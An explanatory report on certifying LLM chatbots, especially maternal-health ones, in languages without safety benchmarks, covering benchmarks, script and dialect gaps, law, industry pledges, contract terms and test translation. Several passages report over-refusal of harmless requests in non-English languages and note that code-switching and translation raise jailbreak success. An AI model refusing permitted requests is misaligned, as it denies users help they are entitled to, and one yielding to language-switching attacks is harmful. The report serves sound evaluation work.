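# Certifying AI systems for languages that have no benchmarks

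## What is missing when a language has no benchmarks

When a regulator, a buyer or an independent body certifies an AI system, it formally declares that the system meets stated requirements within a stated scope. For text-based systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, certifiers rely heavily on tests. Researchers have written most of these tests for English and a few other widely used languages, but people use the systems in far more. Many of those other languages have no safety test, no collection of hostile prompts and no agreed list of harms, yet a hospital or a ministry may still have to decide whether to let the public use the system.

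### The tools a certifier normally uses

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model is tested on the same items, so a certifier can compare one model with another, or with an earlier version of itself. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry-backed association MLCommons, has over 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, and MLCommons kept both the prompts and the grading model hidden from the systems under test. Under MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, graders count the answers that break the guidelines and compare the count with those of several reference models, the best openly available ones of modest size. Because the grade is relative, it has no meaning in a language until somebody has run the reference models in that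 language too. As of late 2025, MLCommons offered the benchmark in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development.

A red-team corpus is a collection of prompts that testers write to provoke unsafe behaviour. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes one called MultiJail, whose makers translated 315 English prompts into nine languages. Such a collection also becomes a benchmark once someone stops changing the prompts and adds a scoring rule.

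Both depend on a harm taxonomy, a list of defined kinds of harm that a test looks for, which limits what the test can find. The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety, which Mustafa and Wu also review, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. None of the seven is in the taxonomies of MLCommons or of Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail model (a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers for harmful content). A chatbot could therefore answer badly in all seven categories without losing marks on a test that follows those taxonomies.

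With 24,000 answers to grade, the grader is rarely a person. It is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides by Sitaram, gives a small example. The judge receives two explanations of quantum entanglement and an instruction to compare them for clarity, accuracy and completeness. It picks the second and gives a one-sentence reason. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, describes automated evaluations as ones that software grades, often an LLM. How far to trust a judge in a language it handles poorly is a separate problem.

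A certifier usually picks the harms that matter for the product, finds a benchmark that covers them, runs it, scores the answers, and then compares the score with a threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work similarly in its draft guidance, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. None of this is settled even for English, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. MLCommons (2026) hopes to condense benchmark results into a risk label that procurement staff can read.

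Private bodies already audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. According to the think tank CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions and monitor performance. The standard sets no empirical metrics for the model itself, a gap MLCommons wants to fill. A certified supplier may therefore still be unable to say how often its chatbot gives a dangerous answer in Bengali.

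### Fitness for purpose

A system is fit for purpose if it does a stated job, for stated users, well and safely enough for the stakes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to find out whether it can do specific tasks. A health service that buys a chatbot needs to know both.

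A tester first needs to know what job the system is meant to do, because without that there is nothing to test. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for maternal health in India, available in English, Hindi and Assamese, and defines its job narrowly. The chatbot answers routine questions from vetted guidance, recognises symptoms that need same-day or immediate care, and encourages users to stay engaged with health information. It does not offer diagnoses, prescriptions or individual treatment advice. A tester can turn most of this description into test items.

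Users matter as much. In an example from Sitaram, a police officer in India asks which exercises would ease knee pain from long hours on his feet. The chatbot suggests a Nordic track, foam balance trainers and stretches against wall-mounted bars. The answer is fluent and the physiotherapy may be sound, but the equipment is uncommon in India, and police workplaces there rarely have such bars. The acceptable error rate also depends on the stakes, so a rate that is fine for a recipe assistant is intolerable when a user reports bleeding at seven months of pregnancy. NIST (2026) introduces a framework for assessing the real-world outcomes of AI systems, and likewise starts from the observation that requirements and methods vary a good deal between applications.

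The claim that a system "supports language X" doesn't specify a task, users or a level of risk, and the evidence behind it is often slight. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, 2026) reviewed the published documents for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. About a third reported no multilingual tests, and four reported multilingual safety tests: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the tests that exist for the languages with the least digital text, 29% cover translation, 25% cover sentiment and similar classification, and about 1% cover safety. A developer can therefore have respectable scores in such a language without knowing how the model answers a frightened patient.

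### Scarcity of data, of tests and of institutions

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models, however many people speak it. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

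Mustafa and Wu call this data scarcity and distinguish it from two other shortages that often accompany it. One is evaluation scarcity, the absence of tests designed for a language. Bengali is better off here than its label suggests, because it has at least two safety benchmarks of its own. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand on topics such as etiquette during power cuts and the difference between zakat (the alms that Islam requires) and voluntary charity. BanglaGuard measures how often a model declines harmless prompts and how often it answers harmful ones. Even so, neither benchmark covers any variety of the language other than standard Bengali.

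Institutional scarcity is a shortage of research groups, trained annotators and community representation. Building tests for low-resource languages often takes several institutions and outside funding. AfriHate, a hate-speech benchmark for 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund. The Collective Intelligence Project warns in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that countries in the Global South may deploy AI widely without the infrastructure to evaluate it.

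Distinguishing the three gaps is useful because they need different remedies. More Bengali text on the web would probably make models better at Bengali, but it would give a certifier no evidence that they had become safe. A new benchmark would supply that evidence, though it would not itself improve any model. A benchmark that a visiting research team builds and leaves behind will become outdated if no local body has the staff to revise it.

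### Which language, exactly

The deployment language is the language, including dialect and script, in which people will use the system. Its everyday name is not specific enough for a certificate.

Script is the clearest case. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation. Hindi is usually written in Devanagari, but 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters, as were 73% of the Telugu messages. Several models sorted a sample of 3,153 messages, in six South Asian languages and English, into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. On weighted F1, a combined accuracy score out of 100, the stronger models scored 1 to 8 points lower on average for messages in Latin letters. The gap reached 24 points for Nepali with some models. GPT-4o judged that a Hindi message in Latin letters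 asking what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month was too vague to classify, but it classified a very similar Marathi question in Devanagari as a non-emergency.

Two checks suggest that the script itself lowers models' scores, rather than sloppier writing by people who type in Latin letters. The team translated 453 health prompts from English and produced each in both scripts with identical content, and the models they tested still scored 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters. They also had GPT-4o convert the real Latin-letter messages into native script, which raised one model's score (Qwen3) from 70.5 to 78.0, almost exactly its score on messages that users had typed in native script.

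Averaged over the four best models, switching from native script to Latin letters only slightly lowered the share of true emergencies caught, from 66.8% to 65.4%. The main change was in harmless questions, where the models set aside 25.2% as lacking information, up from 12.8%. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but Hindi speakers' typing habits will change more slowly. A certificate for "Hindi" based on items in Devanagari leaves out the way most of these women write.

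Dialect raises the same difficulty. IndoSafety found that models which looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. Code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages in one sentence or conversation, is ordinary usage for many speakers, and it can also weaken a model's defences. Sitaram's slides include a real question to a cataract-surgery chatbot in Bengaluru, "Can I eat before the kanna operation?" One set of experiments in the review by Mustafa and Wu found that switching languages within a sentence raised the success rate of attacks by 46.7% over attacks in English alone. Yet 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks in that review account only for the standard written language.

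### How large the gap is

Uppadhyay and colleagues audited the tests as well as the model releases. Their survey, first released in April 2026 and revised in October, covers 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets and 219 languages. In the April version, 82 languages (37%, though the abstract gives 36%) appear in only one benchmark, and 48 appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check results for those 48 against a second dataset. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 least-resourced typically have tests for one to three. The benchmarks include only two of the more than 1,400 living languages of Oceania.

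Safety is among the least covered categories. Of some 2,400 pairings of a dataset with a language, roughly 25 are for safety according to the audit's text, though the percentages in its chart imply nearer to 100. Nearly two-thirds of the 219 languages fall into the two classes with the least digital text, and even on the chart's higher figure, those 140 or so languages share only about eight safety pairings.

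The same audit found that 56% of the pairings consist of material translated from English. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which annotated 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024, classed 61.4% of the benchmarks as untranslated. The audit's figure counts pairings and the survey's counts benchmarks, so a single English test in thirty translations counts thirty times in the audit and once in the survey. When Uppadhyay and colleagues count by dataset, 53% are original and 35% are translations, which is fairly close to the survey's result. Original tests are common, but each tends to serve few languages, and in the least-resourced class only about a fifth of the material is native. Health makes up only 4.5% of the whole collection that Wu and colleagues assembled.

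Mustafa and Wu, writing in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of which test safety and ten general language ability. Only eight of the 37 are fully native-authored, meaning that speakers originally wrote the items in the language being tested. Another 25 mix native, translated and machine-generated material, two are entirely translated and two are entirely machine-generated. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. People evidently know how to write tests in these languages, but have mostly written them for general ability rather than safety. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent.

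These counts involve some judgement. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks blind, the two scorers agreed exactly on only 51% of the scores. Native authorship was one of the points they agreed on least, and they tightened their definitions afterwards. The review also leans towards English-language venues, so a certifier would do well to ask local universities before concluding that a language has no test.

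### A chatbot in a language of two million speakers

Suppose a supplier offers a regional health service a maternal-health chatbot. Most of the service's patients speak a language with two million speakers and two main dialects. They learned its script at school but mostly type in Latin letters on their phones, mixing in many words from the national language. The supplier lists the language as "supported" and includes a good safety grade for English. The language has no safety benchmark, red-team corpus or local harm taxonomy. The case is invented, but the Indian deployments above have most of its features.

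Before signing, the health service would need to know at least the following:

- What exactly the chatbot is for, and which requests it should pass to a nurse.
- How patients will write to it. Jha and colleagues found real queries to be short, vague and code-mixed, often with no mention of how far along the pregnancy was. Tidy test sentences would flatter the system.
- How often it misses an emergency in this language. MATRI's developers tested the same 150 patient profiles in each of their three languages. The system flagged every immediate emergency in English, missed one in Hindi and missed three in Assamese. With about 45 such cases per language the differences could be chance, but a pooled figure alone would have concealed them.
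- How often it errs the other way. MATRI raised a false alarm in 13.3% of the cases that needed no urgent care. Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request as if it were dangerous, can be far worse in a language that a model has seldom met. In one experiment that Mustafa and Wu cite, filters that treat statistically unusual text as a sign of attack blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali.
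- Whether the advice fits local medicine and local life. Among the questions that Indian users contributed to a community benchmark, Sitaram quotes one from a person with low blood pressure who wants to fast for the festival of Shivratri.
- Which harms an imported taxonomy would leave out. Another contributor to the same benchmark could not talk freely to her gynaecologist, a family friend who told her mother everything. A breach of confidence inside the family may rank higher for these patients than several of the standard hazards.
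- Who graded the answers, and whether they could read the language and also knew the medicine.
- What happens after launch: who reads the conversations, who can switch the chatbot off, and whether the supplier may replace the underlying model without a new test.

MATRI's developers could answer many of these questions because they had a partner hospital, maternal-health experts to label cases, and 781 real queries from an existing service. The health service in the example may have a few weeks to decide and two midwives who read the language.

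An organization deploying a chatbot in a language with no benchmarks has three main ways to get the missing evidence. It can translate an existing test into that language, which is quick and keeps the results comparable with results from elsewhere. It can commission a new test from speakers of the language, who would write the items and help decide what counts as harm. Or it can release the chatbot to a limited group under tight restrictions and rely on post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence of how the chatbot behaves in real use.

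## What laws, commitments and contracts ask for today

Very few laws require a supplier to test a chatbot in the language its users speak. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a buyer must rely mostly on older laws about translation and official languages, on developers' voluntary promises, and on the contract.

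### The EU AI Act

The Act's high-risk systems include stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and the triage of emergency patients (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). A maternal-health chatbot that decides which symptoms need same-day care could qualify on either ground. One that only gives general diet advice may well not be high-risk, and its supplier would then have none of the duties described here.

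An amending regulation that extends the deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the Annex I products.

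Five of the duties bear on language, but none explicitly requires a test in each deployment language. The duty on data offers the best argument for one. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the rule, a provider's data sets must take into account the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. That list does not include language, but it is hard to describe the setting of a chatbot for expectant mothers without mentioning the language they write in. The Act's definition of intended purpose also covers what a provider states in its sales material, so a provider that advertises a language has arguably made it part of the intended purpose, and would struggle to defend a file of test results in English alone.

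The supplier could answer that a translated English test reflects the setting well enough, or that data in the national language from the same region does. No authority has had to rule on either argument, because the duty is not yet in force. *Recital 122*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds an incentive to use data from the intended setting. Providers who have trained and tested a system on such data should be presumed to comply with the corresponding rule on data. They would still have to show that the system is accurate.

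Articles 13 and 15 require providers to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. A single average over all languages seems to satisfy that wording, even if the system does badly in one of them. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. The results of Khullar and colleagues make it hard to argue that providers can't foresee a drop in accuracy when people type Hindi in Latin letters. "When appropriate", the instructions must include the system's performance for specific groups of people, which could include speakers of a particular language.

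The instructions should be in a language that the deployer, here the health service, can easily understand. This helps the staff who run the chatbot, but it doesn't show how well the chatbot writes to patients.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements (Article 43). For most Annex III systems, the provider does this alone. A medical device that needs outside approval goes to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, which examines the file. Both assessors apply the requirements above, so either could pass a system that has no results for some of the languages it supports.

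Adding a language later may not require a new assessment. The provider needs one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that announced at the outset that more languages would follow could argue that it had foreseen the change.

Once the system is on the market, Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. This monitoring could reveal failures that no earlier test had looked for, but providers do not have to break the data down by language. If speakers of one language send 2% of the messages, a serious problem in that language will barely change the overall figures.

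### Human review and equal service

Some older laws deal with language more directly. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating on grounds that include national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services' 2024 rule under that section requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

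The rule took effect in July 2024. A March 2025 executive order made English the official language of the United States and revoked an earlier order on language services, but an executive order cannot repeal a regulation. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left its translation requirement in place, and that requirement was still in force at the end of the year. The department can amend it through new rulemaking, so a hospital that relies on it should check the current text.

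A hospital that drafts discharge instructions in English and has a language model translate them clearly falls under this requirement. A chatbot that composes its answer directly in Spanish may not, because the regulation defines machine translation as automated translation between languages, and the chatbot has no source text to translate. Having a translator approve every live reply would also be impractical, especially overnight. The rule works better for a chatbot that chooses from a fixed set of answers, since a translator can check each answer once.

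Laws on official languages instead set requirements by comparing the service that two groups of speakers receive. Under a 2011 law, many public bodies in Wales must follow Welsh language standards. For example, a body that publishes an app may have to make it work fully in Welsh and treat Welsh no less favourably than English. Canada's Official Languages Act gives the public a right to federal services in English or French in many circumstances. In *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the two services must be of equal quality, and that this can require different content for each community, not just a translation.

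Neither statute was written with AI in mind, so applying them to a chatbot is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Suppose a Welsh health board's chatbot caught 95% of emergencies in English and 80% in Welsh. On any ordinary reading, the board would be treating Welsh speakers less favourably, and it could discover this only by testing the chatbot in both languages. An equality law therefore creates a stronger reason to test than a human-review rule, even though neither uses the word "test".

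Equality laws would allow services in two languages to be equally poor. They also protect only the languages that legislators have chosen to recognise, which leaves out most languages without benchmarks.

### The New Delhi commitments

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as two voluntary pledges. Companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. *India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani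 AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

The pledge on languages is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". India's IT ministry said the aim was to ensure the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*). *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) adds that the companies will work together on flexible tools and benchmarks. An agency report in the Lokmat Times describes the companies as "preserving flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

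None of these accounts mentions a list of languages, a minimum number of test items or a pass mark. A company that added one Hindi benchmark and one that tested 40 languages with native speakers could both report that they had kept the promise.

The reporting arrangements are also loose. According to The Asia Group, the usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but the group gives no date for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, in which developers answer set questions about their own practices. A company could answer those questions without publishing a score for any language.

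By late September 2026, seven months after the language pledge was announced, the signatories appeared to have published no joint report on it. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promises to track commitments from all the summits, which may eventually produce such a report. Some related work exists, but it is hard to credit to the pledge. Two days before the announcement, Smith and Crampton (2026) described Microsoft's existing plans in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*. The plans included a pilot set of 7,000 text-and-image prompts in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean, to extend MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. Each of those languages has tens of millions of speakers. By July 2026 AILuminate covered English, French and Chinese, and the other five were still to come.

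A separate and larger pledge followed in September. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including the OpenAI Foundation and six of the eleven from New Delhi. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language within five years. The text of the pledge, Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, includes a promise of benchmarks to measure progress but sets no minimum standard for releasing a product.

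*Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory does, though the coalition is still working out its governance. An example it repeats from the foundation shows why a buyer might not want to wait. When a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken, a model could translate this into English as having "thrown away water".

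In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the New Delhi pledge as a massive step forward but warned that it could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They are partly worried about what companies would test. For a service that gives reproductive-health information in Tagalog, they want prompts on that subject that reflect the social barriers women face in the Philippines, since a general test of Tagalog would reveal much less. They also ask for evaluators who are independent of the companies, and for detailed results to be published regularly even when companies test their own systems. The pledge as reported requires neither, so their criticism seems fair, though it remains a prediction until companies report.

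### What developers recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of how developers think multilingual testing should work. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its brief, dated 7 July, cites the New Delhi commitments. The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks, but most of its advice on method would apply equally well to a health chatbot.

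The Forum concedes that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few well-resourced ones. It advises developers not to rely solely on machine-translated English benchmarks, unvalidated LLM judges, prompts in a single language or one aggregate score. It recommends that they report how much graders disagreed and break results down by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by the technique used to provoke the model. It also recommends checking an LLM judge separately in each language before trusting it.

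The Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a developer that finds unsafe answers in some language may not know whether the model or the filters around it are at fault. Similarly, a supplier may give a buyer the underlying model's published scores, but these are weak evidence about the product patients will use, which has its own instructions, filters and medical content.

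The Forum accepts that nobody can test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in depth, so it suggests tiers. High-priority languages would get full coverage, some others would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a "minimum safety floor" and targeted research. The Forum does not define the floor. Priority depends partly on the number of speakers, so a language with two million speakers would probably end up in the bottom tier.

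The Forum wants tests of attempts to break a model's safeguards to cover more languages, because an attacker can translate a forbidden request into any language. This reasoning about attackers is sound, but it gives a developer no comparable reason to check whether the model understands a description of heavy bleeding in the same language.

All of this is advice from an industry body to its own industry, and practice falls well short of it. In the release documents that Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed, few developers published any multilingual safety results, let alone results this detailed. Still, a buyer who asks for figures by dialect and script can point out that the developers' own association recommends producing them.

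### What a buyer can put in the contract

Public buyers in Europe can start from model contract clauses for AI, which a network of procurement officials maintains with support from the European Commission and revised in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses turn many of the AI Act's requirements into obligations that the supplier owes the buyer, including the requirement that data suit the setting where the system is used. A buyer can therefore hold a supplier to those obligations before the Act's deadlines, and for a chatbot that does not count as high-risk. Because the clauses follow the Act's wording, the buyer still has to specify the language in the contract.

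The health service in the example could ask for the following terms:

- The contract names the deployment language fully: both dialects, the traditional script and Latin letters, and messages that mix in the national language. In the EU this would also make it harder for the supplier to argue later that the language was outside the intended purpose.
- The supplier hands over its existing results for that language, broken down as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. It states which items are translations, who graded the answers and how anyone checked the grader. If it has no results, it says so in writing.
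- Payment depends on an acceptance test, which the chatbot must pass before patients use it. The health service's midwives write or approve the items and keep them from the supplier until the day, so that nobody can tune the product to them. The supplier may not use them for training afterwards.
- The acceptance test has a fixed limit for missed emergencies and another for false alarms and over-refusal. It also has a limit on how far the results may fall below those in the national language. The last of these borrows the idea of equal service from Welsh and Canadian law, and the fixed limits prevent two equally bad results from passing.
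- A qualified person approves every fixed text that matters most, such as the message telling a woman to go to hospital now. The chatbot sends that message word for word and does not compose its own. This applies the American review rule where review is feasible.
- The health service may bring in an outside evaluator of its own choice and publish the findings. Bhatia and colleagues point out that companies' access schemes for researchers let the companies select their evaluators, and that independent testers have faced legal threats.
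- The supplier gives notice before it changes the underlying model, and repeats the acceptance test in the deployment language first. Without such a term, the health service could approve one model in March and be using another by June.
- The supplier reports errors and complaints separately for each language, and the health service can switch the chatbot off in one language without ending the whole contract.

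A small health service is unlikely to get all of these terms from a large developer, which usually sells on standard conditions. It may do better with the local company that builds the chatbot on the developer's model, but that company can promise only what it controls. The company can run an acceptance test and keep records by language, but it may have no say over when the developer withdraws a model. Several health services whose patients share the language could buy together, which would give them more bargaining power and let them split the cost of writing the test items.

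If the supplier will agree to only one of these terms, the acceptance test is probably the one to keep. Suppliers may find it easier to offer a general warranty that the chatbot is safe in every supported language. A warranty may help the health service recover money after a patient is harmed, but it gives midwives no evidence beforehand of how the chatbot will answer patients.

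## The case for translating existing tests

A health service that makes payment depend on an acceptance test needs a test to use. The quickest way to get one is to translate an existing English test. Most builders of multilingual benchmarks do this when the model has to write free text, as a chatbot does. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 public free-text benchmarks, and people wrote or collected the material directly in the target languages for only four of them.

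### What a translated test offers

Machine translation is cheap. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) projects that translating 2,113 English items into 11 languages would cost about $97, or roughly $4 per thousand translations. That excludes repairs and the trial runs used to choose the translator. Human checking costs more but is still manageable. At two minutes an item, a bilingual midwife could read 400 translated prompts in about 13 hours.

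An existing test also brings a harm taxonomy and a scoring rule that other people have already used and criticised. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 harmful requests on 44 topics and its own grader. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues translated all of it into eight languages for *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). Two midwives with a few weeks are unlikely to think of 44 kinds of dangerous request. The imported list will leave out some local harms, but the midwives can add them, which is easier than starting without a list.

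The main advantage of translating a test is that each item can be compared with its English original. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but complies with the same request in Turkish, the tester has found a specific failure and can show the supplier both answers. A tester can't do this with two unrelated tests, because a lower score on one might only mean that its questions were harder. Translation may also change an item's difficulty, which weakens the comparison but does not make it worthless.

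Al Sahili and colleagues ran two small open models on matched items in 12 languages, including English. One of their source tests, XSTest, mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in most languages as in English, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single combined score would have hidden that one model refused too little and the other too much.

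Matched items can also show when adapting a model has damaged its safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) small open models on harmless material in nine languages. After training on Portuguese, one version of Google's Gemma granted four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The versions of that model trained on other languages generally became stricter in English. A local company that adapted the model and retested it only in English would have missed the problem.

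If the health service's contract limits how far the system's results may fall below its results in the national language, the service also needs translated tests, because it can check that limit only by asking the same questions in both languages.

### From an English test to a usable one

Psychologists faced this task long before chatbots existed, because schools, clinics and employers use the same ability and personality tests in many countries. Their standard is the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), which a six-person committee prepared between 2005 and 2015. Its 18 guidelines fall into six groups: conditions to meet before starting, test development, confirmation, administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. The committee wrote them for tests of people, but most of the advice also suits tests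 of models.

The developer first chooses a source test. Under the guidelines, the developer needs the owner's permission and must check that the test's subject means much the same thing to both populations. An item about a rejected health-insurance claim, for example, has no counterpart where care is free. The tester should also leave out items that would measure skill rather than safety. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, dropped a set of prompts about copyrighted material for this reason. The model reproduced song lyrics in English on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so a good result in Yoruba would have shown only that the model was poor at the language.

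Harmful prompts are awkward to translate. Hawkins and colleagues used Google Translate because language models often refused to translate them. Human translators may be tempted to soften a prompt. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, therefore told its translators to preserve the harmful intent and to flag anything untranslatable instead of cleaning it up.

Other advice depends on the translation tool. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) used NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), Meta's open translation model for about 200 languages. NLLB tended to skip sentences in longer passages and to add invented content when given only a name or date, so the paper recommends translating one sentence at a time. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) used LLMs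 and recommends translating a question and its answer options together. When earlier teams translated them separately, the grammar often didn't match, and in some languages a gendered ending could reveal the right option.

Somebody then has to check the translation. In back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the original puts the item back into English, and the tester compares the two English versions. A buyer can make this comparison without knowing the language, but it is not enough on its own, because the second translator may happen to turn a wrong word back into the right English one, and a clumsy back-translation can make a good item look bad.

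A native speaker should therefore read the items themselves. Hawkins and colleagues had native speakers read all 440 prompts in each language and rewrite the inaccurate ones. The reviewers for IndicSafe sampled 50 to 100 prompts per language, marked each one acceptable or not, and had the bad ones retranslated or dropped. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes another affordable combination for six languages: an automatic quality score, native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language, and a second scoring of the models' answers after translation into English.

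Some items need adapting as well as translating. A temperature of 101°F should become 38.3°C, an American brand of painkiller should become one that local pharmacies sell, and a reference to the law on abortion or maternity leave should fit the country. Each change makes the item more realistic but also makes it differ more from the English version. One solution is to make the same change to the English item and rerun it.

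The tester then runs the chatbot and scores its answers. Hawkins and colleagues translated the answers into English for the existing grader, arguing that a rough translation is usually enough to tell whether a model has complied. That is probably true for a request for bomb-making instructions, but less so for medical advice, where a translator that turns broken waters into "thrown away water" could change the grade. Al Sahili and colleagues instead had an LLM judge read each answer in its original language alongside the English prompt, so the grade depends on how well the judge handles that language.

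The tester should log failed items at every stage. A translator is most likely to refuse the most harmful prompts, so a team that drops failed items without recording them may end up with a milder test than the original. The ITC guidelines likewise require developers to document their changes, so later users can judge whether the two versions are comparable.

### How machine translation affects scores

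Rajaee and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on whether a person or a machine translated the test. They used four tests. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In PAWS-X, it decides whether two sentences are paraphrases; in XCOPA, it picks the more likely cause or effect of an event; and in XStoryCloze, it picks the right ending for a short story. Each test already existed in 7 to 15 languages through human translation. They then machine-translated all four into 198 languages with NLLB and compared models' accuracy on the human and machine translations wherever both existed.

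Scores on the human and machine translations differed little on average. The paper reports an average difference of less than 1.5 points in its introduction and about 2.6 in its results, while the rounded scores in its main table give about 2. Some individual differences were much larger, in both directions. On the story test in Burmese, the model AYA-101 scored 94% on the human translation and 86% on the machine translation. On the cause-and-effect test in Quechua, an older model, XLM-R, scored 49% on the human translation, no better than guessing, and 59% on the machine translation.

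The team also used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, to check whether each model's best and worst languages stayed the same. The introduction reports an average of 0.95, but the ten values in the table range from 0.77 to 0.99 and average 0.87. By either average, a machine-translated test seems a fair guide to which languages a model handles badly.

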